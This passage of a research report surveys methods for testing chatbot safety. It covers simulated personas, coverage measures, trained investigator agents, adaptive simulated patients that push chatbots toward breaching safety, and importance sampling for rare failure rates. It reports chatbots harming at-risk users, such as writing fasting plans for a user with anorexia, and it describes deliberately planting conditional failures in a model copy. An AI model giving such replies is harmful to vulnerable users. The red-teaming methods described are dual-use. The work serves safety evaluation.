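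Paglieri and colleagues compared the best program with four other methods on ten questionnaires not used in the search. They also compared 100 personas from each method with 1,000 real people who had taken a personality test.

| Method | Coverage of new questionnaires | Coverage of real people's answers | KL divergence from real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved program | 82% | 62.9% | 0.99 |
| Nemotron Personas | 73% | 51.5% | 3.00 |
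| Program written by Claude Opus 4.6 for high diversity | 65% | 54.1% | 2.16 |
| Concordia's invented memories | 49% | 44.0% | 3.73 |
| Name only | 44% | 28.1% | 5.03 |

The evolved program's personas were also mostly believable. Three models judged between 93% and 99% of them realistic.

However, the size of its lead over Nemotron is uncertain. On the new questionnaires, Nemotron's hull volume was 0.24 with 25 personas and 0.08 with 100. A larger random sample from the same dataset should span more space, so something else must have differed between the two measurements.

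The questionnaire scores are also partly circular. One of the axes for the published persona Alfie's setting is trust in institutions, and his description gives his score on it as 0.977, so a model playing him can largely take the right answers from the description. A scene in which two personas argue after a car crash is better evidence of real variety. Personas from the other methods stayed polite even when a distracted driver had badly damaged their car, while some of the evolved personas lost their temper.

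### Whether detail adds variety

*Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) tested whether detailed personas lead to more varied text than short ones. Two large models answered 100 creative writing prompts in the role of 100 personas. Each persona had a detailed version (for example, a PR manager with knowledge of press releases for influencers) and a short one ("a PR manager").

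The researchers measured repetition by compressing the answers, since repetitive text compresses more. DeepSeek-V3's compression ratio was 2.36 without a persona, 2.30 with a short persona and 2.27 with a detailed one. Llama 3.3's ratio was 2.71 with either persona. Asking Llama for answers as short as human ones lowered its ratio to 2.51, a much bigger change than any persona produced.

Kambhatla and colleagues also found that questions models wrote on behalf of personas were more repetitive than questions people wrote. The ratios were 2.84 and 3.20 in two synthetic datasets, compared with 2.47 and 2.58 in two human ones. This result is more relevant to test users, because they also have to ask questions.

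For safety testing, including users at risk matters more than varying the wording. Saying "I had anorexia" adds only three words to a conversation but can make the usual answer dangerous. A thousand personas with different jobs and hobbies could score well on varied wording and include nobody at risk.

In *Beyond Static Benchmarks*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) simulated internet trolls to test software that detects harmful comments. Each persona combined a user profile, built around randomly chosen Reddit forums, with one of six trolling strategies. To measure the spread of the simulated comments, the researchers used an *embedding*, which represents texts as points and places those with similar meanings close together. On a two-dimensional map of these points, the simulated comments spanned an area of 152, compared with 135 for the widest of eight existing datasets.

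The comments covered a larger area, but the average distance between them was 0.920, slightly below the best two datasets. The area is also a rough measure, because the mapping method, t-SNE, preserves which points are neighbours better than it preserves large distances. Still, the personas added variety. Llama 3.1's vocabulary, for example, grew from 4,044 words without personas to 6,776 with them.

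These findings are compatible, since Kambhatla and colleagues also found that having any persona helped somewhat. Randomness from outside the model may matter more than detail. Lee and colleagues drew forums and strategies at random, whereas a detailed job description mostly expands on what the model would have produced anyway. If so, testers should choose each user's traits with ordinary software and use the model only for the writing.

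### Even spread or realistic frequencies

Paglieri and colleagues distinguish two aims for a set of test users. *Support coverage* means including every kind of user, however rare, while *density matching* means including each kind as often as it occurs among real users. These aims conflict when the number of test users is limited.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tester can afford 20 test users:

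| Group | Share of real users | Failure rate | Even set | Matched set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, no eating disorder | 90% | 1% | 5 | 18 |
| Teenager, no eating disorder | 8% | 2% | 5 | 2 |
| Adult with an eating disorder | 1.5% | 20% | 5 | 0 |
| Teenager with an eating disorder | 0.5% | 50% | 5 | 0 |

The even set covers all four groups, but 13 of its 20 test users would have to change groups to match the real frequencies. Its expected failure rate is about 18%, while the true rate is 1.6%. The matched set is as close to the real frequencies as a set of 20 users can be, and its expected failure rate of 1.1% is much closer to the true rate. But it covers only two of the four groups, and users in the other two account for a third of all failures.

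Paglieri and colleagues point out that a tester can resample a population that covers everything to match any frequencies. In this example, weighting each group by its share of real users brings the even set's expected rate to 1.6%. But the tester has to know those shares, and the estimate would be very imprecise because 90% of the weight falls on five test users. Weighting cannot correct the matched set, because it contains nobody with an eating disorder.

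In the personality comparison, the evolved program did best on both aims, but the conflict between them still matters. The other methods had produced people so similar to each other that almost any added variety would have made the group more realistic. Personality traits also vary widely among ordinary people, whereas the conditions that matter most for safety can be very rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, so a test in which half the users show these signs would include them about 700 times too often.

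### Four ways to measure coverage

The most direct measure of coverage is the share of cells filled, where a cell is one profile or one combination of trait values. The share depends on which kind of cell is counted. With ten traits of three values each, there are 59,049 profiles, and 1,000 test users can fill at most 1.7% of them. About 15 well-chosen users can fill all 405 pairs of values from different traits, but they fill only about 0.03% of the profiles.

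For histories, a cell could be a pair of consecutive sessions, such as talk of dieting followed by signs of distress. If each session has one of five states, there are 25 such pairs, and two histories of twenty sessions could include them all without either containing five dieting sessions in a row.

A second approach measures the distance from each possible user to the nearest test user. If *z₁, …, z_N* are the positions of the test users, then

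coverage = share of points *x* for which min_i ‖x − z_i‖ ≤ k.

Paglieri and colleagues estimate this share from 10,000 random points. They set the distance *k* so that an evenly spread set of the same size would cover at least 99% of the space, so scores for sets of different sizes aren't comparable. Their program's coverage fell from 82% with 25 personas to 59% with 100 only because *k* shrank.

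Knowing the largest gap in coverage is useful because it shows where to add the next test user. But to measure the distance between profiles, the tester has to decide how many years' difference in age counts as much as the difference between having an eating disorder and not having one.

The distance between two histories could be the number of sessions that differ. Even if testing one history also covered every history that differs from it in up to five of the twenty sessions, testing 1,000 histories would cover less than 0.02% of the possible ones, so testers would first have to group histories that probably have the same effect.

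Embeddings work on any text, so testers don't need a list of traits. A tester can embed personas, messages or whole histories as points and look at their spread. But an embedding reflects meaning in general, so a new hobby may move the point as much as a new illness. In a history of 34,000 tokens, one sentence about anorexia would probably hardly move the point. Embedding each session separately would preserve more of this information.

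The last approach measures activity inside the model. *Neuron coverage* is the share of a model's neurons (small computing units) whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test. This share depends heavily on the threshold. In one experiment with Llama 2, the same tests covered 97% of neurons at a low threshold and 37% at a high one.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, try to measure only the activity that matters for safety. They run 100 harmful prompts through the model, record its internal state, and find the 64 directions in which that state varies most. For a new prompt *x*, the activation of direction *j* is

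f_j(x) = v_j · (h(x) − μ₀),

where *v_j* is the direction, *h(x)* is the model's internal state and *μ₀* is the average state over the 100 harmful prompts.

RACC then computes six scores. Three measure single directions: the share of directions that at least one test activates strongly, the share that rank among the top two for at least one test, and the share of intensity levels reached. The other three measure combinations: the share of pairs of directions that are active together, the share of 32 clusters of harmful prompts that the tests reach, and the share of those clusters with a test far from their centre.

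This could work for conversation histories too, since a tester can run the model on the whole prompt, including memories, and record its resulting internal state. But Wei and colleagues tested only single prompts, and their main experiments used three small open models. Outside testers can't see the internal states of ChatGPT or Claude.

RACC is also poorly suited to failures that depend on the user, because it is meant to give no credit for harmless prompts, and a question about losing weight is harmless from most people. A tester would probably have to replace the 100 harmful prompts with conversations in which ordinary questions are risky for the person asking, but no published test shows whether that works.

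### Whether higher coverage finds more failures

Early results for neuron coverage looked promising. In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) started with 1,500 ordinary questions and added 500 *jailbreak* prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful answers. Across four models, adding these prompts raised neuron coverage in the attention layers, which relate the words of a text to each other, by an average of 15.2%. Adding 500 paraphrases of the ordinary questions raised it by only 3.2%.

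However, jailbreak prompts are also strange pieces of text. Coverage may have risen because the prompts were unusual, whether or not they caused failures.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, separated these explanations. They made small changes to the spelling or wording of texts that a model had handled correctly. Some changes led the model to a wrong answer and others did not. In one example, changing "How" to "Htow" had no effect, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" caused an error.

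Coverage rose almost as much with the harmless changes as with the harmful ones, with an average difference of only about 0.3 percentage points across 33 combinations of measure and model type. One measure counts neurons whose activations fall outside the range seen in training. In models of the type used for chatbots, this measure rose by 21.6 points with harmless changes and 22.1 with harmful ones.

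Using neuron coverage to guide test creation increased the number of error-causing texts by less than 5%. Neuron coverage was more useful as a measure of variety. It tracked how widely the texts were spread in 26 of the 33 combinations, and how evenly they covered the different categories in 30.

Irrelevant tests affect RACC less than they affect neuron-level coverage. When Wei and colleagues added harmless prompts to a set of harmful ones, neuron-level coverage rose by 21.6% and RACC by 0.8%. But successful jailbreaks raised RACC only slightly more than the same number of other harmful prompts did (7.7% compared with 5.8%). So even a measure built for safety only weakly separates tests that cause failures from tests that just look dangerous.

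These studies looked at wrong classifications and jailbreaks, so their numbers don't carry over to user profiles. Wan and Wang's experiment with altered images and questions gives some support for covering combinations. Pairwise sets revealed more failures than random sets of the same size, though fewer than sets chosen from other models' failures.

A tester could run the same kind of check on user profiles. After testing a chatbot with every combination of a few traits, they could draw many random sets of 20 profiles from the results and see whether sets with higher coverage contain more failing profiles. The sets need to be the same size because larger sets usually have higher coverage and more failures, even if coverage itself is useless for finding failures. If the sets with higher coverage didn't contain more failing profiles, the tester would have little reason to aim for high coverage.

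### Traits left off the list

Suppose that 15 test users cover all 405 pairs of values for ten traits with three values each, and the tester then adds pregnancy, which had been left out. Its three values (not pregnant, pregnant, gave birth recently) create 90 new pairs. If none of the 15 users is pregnant or has recently given birth, they cover only 30 of these, and coverage drops from 100% to 88% even though the chatbot and the tests haven't changed. If the tester had instead run all 59,049 possible profiles, coverage of profiles would drop from 100% to 33%.

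Before the correction, coverage was 100% even though pregnancy was missing, and the usual advice about fasting may be dangerous during pregnancy. Changing the values can also change coverage. For example, splitting "current eating disorder" into anorexia, bulimia and binge eating can lower coverage even if the testing stays the same.

Automated methods have the same weakness. In the evolved program, a model picks the two or three axes for each setting. If it chose budget and cooking skill for people who want to lose weight, a population could score 100% without including anyone with an eating disorder. The RACC score depends on the 100 prompts used to set it up, and an embedding score depends on which differences the embedding model captures.

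A coverage figure is useful only when reported with the traits, their values and the kind of combination counted. The list of untested combinations is often more informative than the percentage, because a developer can see, for example, that nobody tested the chatbot with a pregnant teenager as the user. Testers can also look for missing traits by reading the conversations in which the chatbot failed. If several failures involve users who had recently lost a parent, bereavement probably belongs on the list of traits.

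## Automated search for conversations that weaken safe behaviour

With a covering array or a set of generated personas, the tester chooses the users before the first conversation starts. In an automated search, a program uses each reply to decide what to try next. It repeats four steps:

1. It proposes a test user and a message, such as a 17-year-old who mentioned anorexia three sessions ago and now asks about skipping lunch.
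2. It sends the message to the chatbot and records the reply.
3. A judge, usually another language model, scores how close the reply came to a failure.
4. The program uses the score to choose the next message or the next test user.

The score should be finer than pass or fail. If 999 of 1,000 replies pass, pass/fail marks give the program almost no information about which conversations are close to failing. On a scale from 0 to 1, a list of low-calorie lunches that ignores the user's illness can score closer to failure than a reply that asks how the user has been eating, and the program can then try variations of the conversation that produced the list.

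### Planning each message from the last reply

In the simplest design, a language model plays the user and plans each message after reading the previous reply, as SIM-VAIL's simulated users did. *The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this planning. The researchers had GPT-5.2 create 50 virtual psychiatric patients, each with a background, a vulnerability, a 20-turn plan for slowly raising the pressure, and a list of replies that would breach safety boundaries for that patient.

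GPT-5.2 also played the patients and judged the replies. Scripted patients followed the plan whatever the chatbot answered, while adaptive patients based each message on the chatbot's last reply. A conversation ended at the first breach or after 20 turns.

| Chatbot | Scripted: conversations with a breach | Scripted: average turn of first breach | Adaptive: average turn of first breach |
|---|---|---|---|
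| DeepSeek-Chat | 98% | 9.14 | 3.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 9.77 | 6.25 |
| Grok 3 | 78% | 8.69 | 4.02 |
| All three | 87.3% | 9.21 | 4.64 |

Adaptive planning halved the time to the first breach, but the overall breach rate was almost the same, at 88%. The 20-turn limit partly explains this, since it gave most scripted patients enough time to reach one too. With a limit of five turns, the adaptive patients would probably have looked far more successful.

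About half of the breaches were promises of certainty, such as telling an anxious user that they will definitely be fine. Cheng and colleagues argue that this can reinforce anxiety disorders, but such promises are much less serious than condoning self-harm, and both count equally toward the 88%. Adaptive patients tended to produce one dominant type of failure, while scripted patients produced a greater variety.

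### Training a model to find failures

A planner of this kind starts afresh with every conversation. Developers can instead train a language model, called an *investigator*, over many attempts so that it gets better at drawing out a chosen behaviour. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) first trained an investigator to predict which prompt had led to a given reply. They then had it generate several prompts for each target reply, and trained it to produce the kind that made the reply more likely. It drew out every harmful behaviour in a test set from Llama 3.1 8B, and 98% of them from the larger Llama 3.3 70B.

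With this training alone, some investigators settled on one trick and used it every time. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the second stage in rounds and penalized prompts that earlier rounds would have produced. In round *i*, the reward for a prompt *x* aimed at a reply *y* is

r_i(x, y) = log p_m(y | x) − λ log p_{i−1}(x | y).

Here *p_m* is the probability that the target model gives the reply, *p_{i−1}* is the probability that the investigators from earlier rounds would write the prompt, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A familiar prompt scores lower than a new one that works equally well. In a search across users, a similar penalty could stop the program from returning 500 near-identical profiles of a teenage user.

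Li and colleagues tested single messages. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, extended the approach to whole conversations with five open models. They tested whether a model withdraws a correct answer when the user objects, whether it ignores a preference the user stated earlier (such as a dietary restriction), and whether it produces harmful text. These are the average success rates across the five models:

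| Method | Withdraws a correct answer | Ignores a stated preference | Produces harmful text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed conversations from older benchmarks | 4% | 25% | Not tested |
| Untrained model with instructions | 2% | 8% | 4% |
| Investigator trained on existing conversations | 10% | 0% | 15% |
| Investigator trained on live replies, writing one turn | 42% | 15% | 77% |
| Investigator trained on live replies, writing two turns | 39% | 19% | 35% |

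The investigators in the last two rows needed a few thousand queries to the target model for each task. The investigator trained on existing conversations used 140,000 conversations for each target, but the same investigator was used for all three tasks. The paper's headline figures of 45%, 19% and 77% use the better result from the last two methods for each model.

Ignoring a stated preference is the task most relevant to user histories. On this task, the fixed conversations exposed more failures on average than any investigator, and they exposed more in three of the five models. The comparison used only 20 cases, which people had helped to write, but it suggests that testers should keep their hand-written cases when they add a search.

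On the first task, the investigators practised on the same 73 questions used to score them. This could inflate the results, but investigators that practised on a single question still succeeded about 30% of the time on average. The search also became less efficient when investigators wrote more turns, possibly because it is harder to work out which message earned the reward. That would make it harder to find failures that build up over months of conversations.

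### Recombining described features

Evolutionary search describes each test as a combination of features and recombines those that came closest to making the chatbot fail. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) uses features such as the category of harm, politeness, slang and typing errors. It starts with 20 random combinations, has a language model write a question for each, and scores the replies. It then swaps features between the best combinations, changes a few at random, and repeats the process.

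The researchers ran STELLAR on six models for two hours each. They gave the same time to random selection, ASTRAL (the older tool described earlier) and 4-wise testing, which aims for t-way coverage with t = 4. On average, the models failed STELLAR's tests at 2.2 times the rate of the best alternative. The failure rate with STELLAR ranged from 27% for GPT-5-chat to 80% for Mistral 7B.

Methods that found more failures did not always find more kinds of failure. Sorokin and colleagues grouped the failures from all methods into clusters and counted how many clusters each method reached. On four of the six models, STELLAR reached 79% to 86% of the clusters, compared with 88% to 92% for random selection and 4-wise testing. On GPT-5-chat, STELLAR reached 98%, compared with 96% for each of the other two.

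STELLAR's features describe a single question, but they could also describe the user's age, illnesses and finances, and the topic of each past session. A tester could start a search over these features from a covering array, so that it tries a wide range of users before concentrating on those who seem most likely to elicit unsafe answers.

A search also collects the judge's mistakes, because it looks for whatever the judge scores as unsafe. STELLAR's judge, GPT-4o-mini, had an F1 score of 0.79 on labelled examples, where 1 would mean no missed failures and no false alarms. A person should therefore read the failures a search returns before anyone counts them.

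### Simulated users in system cards

OpenAI now publishes results from tests with adaptive simulated users. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), these users hold long conversations with the model about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The score is the share of the model's replies that comply with OpenAI's policies.

| Subject | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 82.0% | 99.1% |
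| Emotional reliance | 91.5% | 95.3% |
| Self-harm | 86.8% | 85.6% |

On OpenAI's fixed test for self-harm, by contrast, the score rose from 91.7% to 94.5%. The differences are small, but a developer who ran only the fixed test would have seen an improvement and no sign of a problem.

The same card shows how much such scores can differ from the rates forecast for ordinary use. OpenAI took a sample of real conversations, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and forecast how often replies would break its mental health policy. The forecast was about 0.03% for GPT-5.5 and 0.02% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With the simulated users, 18% of GPT-5.5's replies and 0.9% of Sol's broke the policy.

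The failure rate with simulated users was therefore about 600 times the forecast for GPT-5.5 and about 45 times the forecast for Sol. Much of the gap must exist because most real conversations have nothing to do with mental health. But the ratio differs so much between two models from the same company that testers can't divide the simulated rate by a fixed number to get the forecast.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did better than Sol on all three subjects, and repeats the warning that the error rates don't represent average traffic. Anthropic's recent cards also cover multi-turn conversations. In these tests, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 performed about as well as Mythos 5, with some differences. Anthropic also found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with claude.ai's safety instructions than through the developer interface without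 them. A search through the developer interface may therefore find failures that claude.ai users would not encounter.

### What a search success rate means

If a search finds a failure and the judge was right, that version of the chatbot fails in at least one conversation. A developer can study that conversation and try to fix the cause. But the finding doesn't show how many users will have a conversation like it.

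The success rate doesn't show this either, because it depends on how hard the tester searched. Suppose a chatbot fails in 0.5% of attempts, independently of each other, and the tester stops at the first failure. The chance of finding one within *n* attempts is 1 − 0.995ⁿ:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 500 | 92% |

The chatbot is the same in every row. An adaptive search would usually climb faster, since later attempts build on earlier ones.

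OpenAI's Astra card includes real figures of this kind for *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance that at least one succeeded was 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra. As with PersistBench's three replies per case, the chance for a single attempt could fall anywhere in a wide range, from 0.6% to 8.5% for Astra.

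The design of the search matters as much as its size. Investigators that Huang and colleagues trained without stating the goal succeeded less than 10% of the time with one Mistral model. With the Mistral model unchanged, stating the goal raised the rate to about 40%, and having the investigator choose a general strategy before writing each message raised it to almost 80%.

Published success rates should be accompanied by the search method and budget. To compare two chatbots, testers should run the same search afresh on each. Reusing conversations that caused failures in an old search biases the comparison against the chatbot that search targeted. OpenAI notes that earlier models do worse on its fixed set of adversarial prompts partly because attackers wrote the prompts to defeat those models.

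### Users whom nobody resembles

One objection is that an automated search selects for whatever produces failures, so it may end up with simulated users unlike any real person. A simulated user might disclose anorexia, claim to be a doctor, and change the subject six times in ten messages. A developer could reasonably ask why a failure with such a user should take priority over problems real users report.

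Testers can limit the search to plausible users. Li and colleagues gave their investigator a lower reward for text to which the target model assigned a low probability, which discourages gibberish. In a second study on car navigation, Sorokin and colleagues used rules to exclude impossible combinations. Similar rules could exclude a 12-year-old with a mortgage. But strict limits may exclude the users who matter most, since someone in a manic episode may well write in an improbable way.

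Clinicians can judge whether a conversation is believable better than a formula can. A tester could mix conversations found by the search with real ones, where privacy allows, and ask clinicians which ones a patient might have written. Cheng and colleagues manually reviewed the conversations of 20 virtual patients, but they checked whether the breaches met the criteria, not whether the patients were believable. They argue that people in acute distress often ask for reassurance repeatedly, so a persistent simulated user may be less artificial than it looks.

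When a search finds a failure, the most informative check is to rerun the conversation with ordinary variations. For example, a search might find that, after 12 messages of pressure, a chatbot writes a fasting schedule for a user who once mentioned anorexia. The tester keeps the disclosure, replaces the pressure with ordinary questions about weight, varies the user's age, job and wording, and runs 200 versions. If 60 of them fail, the failure doesn't depend on the unusual user in the original conversation. If none do, the failure probably depends on the pressure, and the developer can give it a lower priority unless the harm is severe.

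Running the same 200 versions without the disclosure would also show whether the history matters. Estimating the failure rate for real users would still require weighting the cases by how often they occur, so the 60 failures in 200 could not be used as that rate.

Tests can also start from real conversations. Anthropic has tested whether Claude can recover when such a conversation has already taken a concerning turn. The users in these conversations are real rather than invented, but the sample includes only conversations that had already gone wrong.

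### When a search finds nothing

A search may find no failures because the chatbot has none, or because the search is bad at finding them. Huang and colleagues' results include clear examples of the second case. The investigator trained on existing conversations never got a model to ignore a stated preference, while the fixed conversations did so in 5% to 40% of cases, depending on the model. On the task about withdrawing correct answers, the fixed conversations produced no failures in three models, but investigators trained on live replies made the same three fail 35% to 52% of the time.

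Testers can measure how good a search is by planting failures for it to find. A developer makes a copy of the chatbot and trains it to fail under a specific condition, such as when a user under 18 has mentioned anorexia in an earlier session. The people running the search then look for the failure with their normal budget, without knowing the condition. Repeating this with many conditions shows what share of planted failures the search detects.

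Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a chatbot has a particular failure. If a search that would detect the failure 90% of the time finds nothing, the chance drops to 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%. If the search would detect it only 20% of the time, the chance drops to 0.40 / 0.90, or about 44%, so the developer has learned very little.

This calculation assumes that planted failures are as hard to find as natural ones. A failure that occurs every time a certain word appears is much easier to detect than one that occurs in 2% of conversations after months of gradual change. The planted set should therefore include failures that depend on several user traits, on earlier sessions and on chance, and testers should report the detection rate separately for each type. A search that finds every failure triggered by a single message, but none that depend on an earlier session, gives no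 reason to believe that a chatbot with memory is safe.

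## Estimating rare failure rates by importance sampling

An automated search finds failures but doesn't show how many users encounter them. Random sampling can estimate how many, but it needs a very large number of tests when failures are rare. *Importance sampling* can reduce that number. The tester draws dangerous cases more often than they occur in real use, then gives each one a smaller weight to correct the estimate. Engineers use the same method to test automated vehicles.

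### Deriving the estimator

Let *h* stand for one user's profile and history, *p(h)* for how often that combination occurs in the reference population, and *f(h)* for the probability that the chatbot fails when it replies to that user. The overall failure rate is

P_fail = Σ p(h) f(h).

Plain sampling draws users according to *p* and counts failures. Suppose the tester draws them from another distribution *q* instead, called the *proposal distribution*. Multiplying and dividing each term by *q(h)* leaves the sum unchanged:

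P_fail = Σ q(h) · [p(h) / q(h)] · f(h).

This is now an average over draws from *q*. The tester draws *n* histories from *q*, runs the chatbot once on each, and calculates

estimate = (1/n) Σ w_i F_i, where w_i = p(h_i) / q(h_i).

*F_i* is one if the chatbot failed on draw *i* and zero otherwise. A history that is 500 times as likely under *q* as under the target distribution gets a weight of 1/500. The estimates average out to the true rate over many repetitions, as long as *q* can draw every history on which the chatbot might fail.

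Suppose dangerous histories make up 0.1% of the population, and the chatbot fails on 5% of them and never on the rest. The true failure rate is then 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005, or one in 20,000. The tester wants a relative standard error of 20%, meaning a standard error one-fifth as large as the failure rate. If the chatbot fails on a share *r* of the draws and all failures have the same weight, the tester needs n = 25(1 − r)/r draws.

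| | Plain sampling | Dangerous histories drawn half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a dangerous history | 1 | 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002 |
| Weight of an ordinary history | 1 | 0.999 / 0.5 = 1.998 |
| Share of draws that fail (*r*) | 0.005% | 2.5% |
| Draws needed | about 500,000 | 975 |
| Failures expected in those draws | 25 | 24 |

The number of failures found largely determines a test's precision. Both tests find about the same number, but importance sampling finds them about 500 times sooner.

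### Effective sample size

In this example the weights take only two values. In practice they can vary a lot, and a few large ones may dominate the result. Statisticians summarize this with the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted observations that would give the same precision:

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i².

If all the weights are equal, the effective sample size is *n*. In the earlier example, 20 test users were spread evenly over four groups and five of them had 90% of the weight, so the effective sample size was about 6.

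The formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the outcome. In importance sampling they are related, so a tester interested in failures should apply the formula only to the failures. It gives 488 for all 975 draws, although the estimate is as precise as one from 500,000 plain draws. For the 24 failures, which all have the same weight, it gives 24.

Now suppose that ordinary histories also fail, once in 100,000 times. The true rate rises to 0.00006. The test includes about 488 ordinary histories, so it has only a 0.5% chance of showing one of these failures. If one appears, it has about 1,000 times the weight of any other failure, and the estimate jumps to about 0.002. The effective sample size of the failures also drops from 24 to about 1, a clear warning that the estimate depends almost entirely on one failure.

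In the other 99.5% of tests, the effective sample size stays at 24 and gives no warning that the estimate is about a sixth too low. As Yang, Mittal and colleagues note in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), this measure describes only the failures the tester has already drawn, so it can stay high while entire types of failure are missing from the sample.

### Histories that the proposal never draws

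The error is worse if *q* leaves out a kind of history altogether. Suppose the tester's dangerous histories all come from users who have disclosed an eating disorder. Another 0.2% of users have talked about dieting for months without naming a disorder, and *q* gives their histories zero probability. If the chatbot fails on 5% of these histories too, the true rate is 0.00015, three times the estimate.

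Nothing in the results would reveal this. The estimate would still be about 0.00005 with a standard error of 20%, and more draws would shrink the standard error without correcting the estimate. The weights should average 1 and here would average 0.998, but with 975 draws that average has a standard error of about 0.03, so the difference would be too small to detect.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) show the same effect with real text. They had a small model write stories and estimated how often a story's toxicity passed a threshold. Two methods with proposals built for that threshold came within 8% of the reference rate. They then lowered the threshold, so that more stories counted as failures, and reused the same samples. Both estimates were about 60% too low because the proposals had rarely produced the newly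 included stories. A tester who widens the definition of a failure after the test therefore needs a new proposal as well as new labels.

As a precaution, testers can reserve some draws for a random sample from *p*, as with the unlisted groups discussed earlier. If a tenth of the 975 draws come from *p*, no weight can exceed 10, and the estimate is right on average over many tests. But the chance that these draws include a failure from the omitted 0.2% is only about 1%, so nearly every test would still miss these failures.

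A tester can also combine several proposals, such as one for eating disorders and one for mania, and divide *p(h)* by the probability of drawing *h* from the whole mixture. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) combines proposals of different strengths in this way to study unusually hard-to-read stories. A mixture covers more of the dangers the tester has thought of, but it doesn't cover unforeseen ones.

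### Wrong frequencies

The weight of 0.002 in the example depends on the assumption that dangerous histories make up 0.1% of the population. If they really make up 1%, the true failure rate is 0.0005, but the test still gives about 0.00005, a tenth of the true rate. If they make up 0.01%, the estimate is ten times too high. Running more tests doesn't correct this error, and the 20% standard error doesn't include it.

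The estimate is really a product of two numbers, 0.1% and 5%, and the tests measured only the 5%.

### Random replies and different users

A failure rate of one in 20,000 may be spread evenly over all users or, as in the example, concentrated in a few. If it is spread evenly, the failures come from randomness in the chatbot's replies, so choosing which users to test doesn't help, and the tester needs a way to make the rare replies more common. If the failures are concentrated in a few users, 475 ordinary runs on those users' histories are enough to measure their 5% failure rate with a relative standard error of 20%. It is harder to find out how many such users there are.

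Most research on language models concerns random replies to a fixed prompt. The rest varies the input, but draws it from an artificial distribution that the researchers specify exactly. Neither approach estimates how failures vary among real users.

### Artificial inputs with known frequencies

Work on this problem in language models goes back to *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024). They defined eight distributions of random text, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or jumbled English words, and estimated how often a small model would choose a particular next token. The model always chose its most likely token, so all the randomness came from the input.

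The events had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the model 65,536 times, too few for plain sampling to produce most of these events even once. To check the estimates, Wu and Hilton ran the model on about 4.3 billion random inputs for each distribution.

They tried four methods. Two use importance sampling, which favours inputs likely to produce the chosen token. The other two extrapolate from the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally. Importance sampling was the most accurate, and all four methods did better than plain sampling on average.

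Wu and Hilton point out that any method of searching for failures can serve as a proposal, as long as the tester can calculate the ratio p/q. Some of the automated searches in the last section could therefore be useful for estimating rates. But a program that changes its approach after each reply may draw histories whose probabilities nobody can calculate.

Importance sampling also has to find some failures. In the same experimental setting, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that the importance sampling methods often gave estimates of zero for the rarest events. The paper's alternative method works with activations instead of text and estimates the probability in stages. For example, if half of the samples at each of 20 stages pass, the probability of passing all of them is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million.

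This avoids most estimates of zero, but the samples come from a distribution fitted to the model's activations, so the estimate is wrong if the fit is poor. The new method was less biased than the best of the older activation methods, but the older one tended to overestimate, so it scored better when the researchers penalized underestimates heavily.

### Rare replies to a fixed prompt

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) keeps the prompt fixed and estimates how often random replies to it are harmful. It first shows that checking a single reply to each prompt is not enough. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely reply was harmful for only 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply when the researchers drew 10,000 random replies to each.

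Importance sampling draws replies from a proposal model, which here is a less safe version of the original model made by altering its activations. It weights each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal. This matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate a rate of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies.

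Yang and colleagues adjust the weights of the model itself until the failure becomes common, while limiting how far the new model departs from the original. They tested this method on more than 300 events with two models. Most events were the appearance of a chosen token in the output, because they could calculate reliable reference values for those. For token events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including the computation used for training.

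Those estimates are still rough. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16. That may be enough to tell a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-million risk, but not to compare two similar chatbots.

Liu and colleagues use *weighted ensemble sampling*, which draws all its text from the original model and so needs no proposal model. The program pauses generation at intervals and groups the unfinished replies by how likely they seem to end in failure. It copies replies in the groups that seem most likely to fail, divides their weight among the copies, and drops some of the other replies. The estimate is right on average however the replies are grouped, but poor grouping makes it less precise.

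On one story prompt with a failure rate of about one in 80,000, the best settings were about twice as efficient as plain sampling, while grouping the replies at random was worse than plain sampling. Even with the best settings, the standard deviation of the estimates across 40 runs was larger than the failure rate, so a single run's estimate could easily be far off.

| Work | What varies | Main events | Reported saving over plain sampling |
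|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Inputs from eight artificial distributions | A chosen next token | No single factor |
| Parulekar and Liu | The same inputs | A chosen next token | No single factor |
| Angell and colleagues | Replies to a fixed prompt | Harmful, flattering or made-up answers | 10 to 20 times fewer samples |
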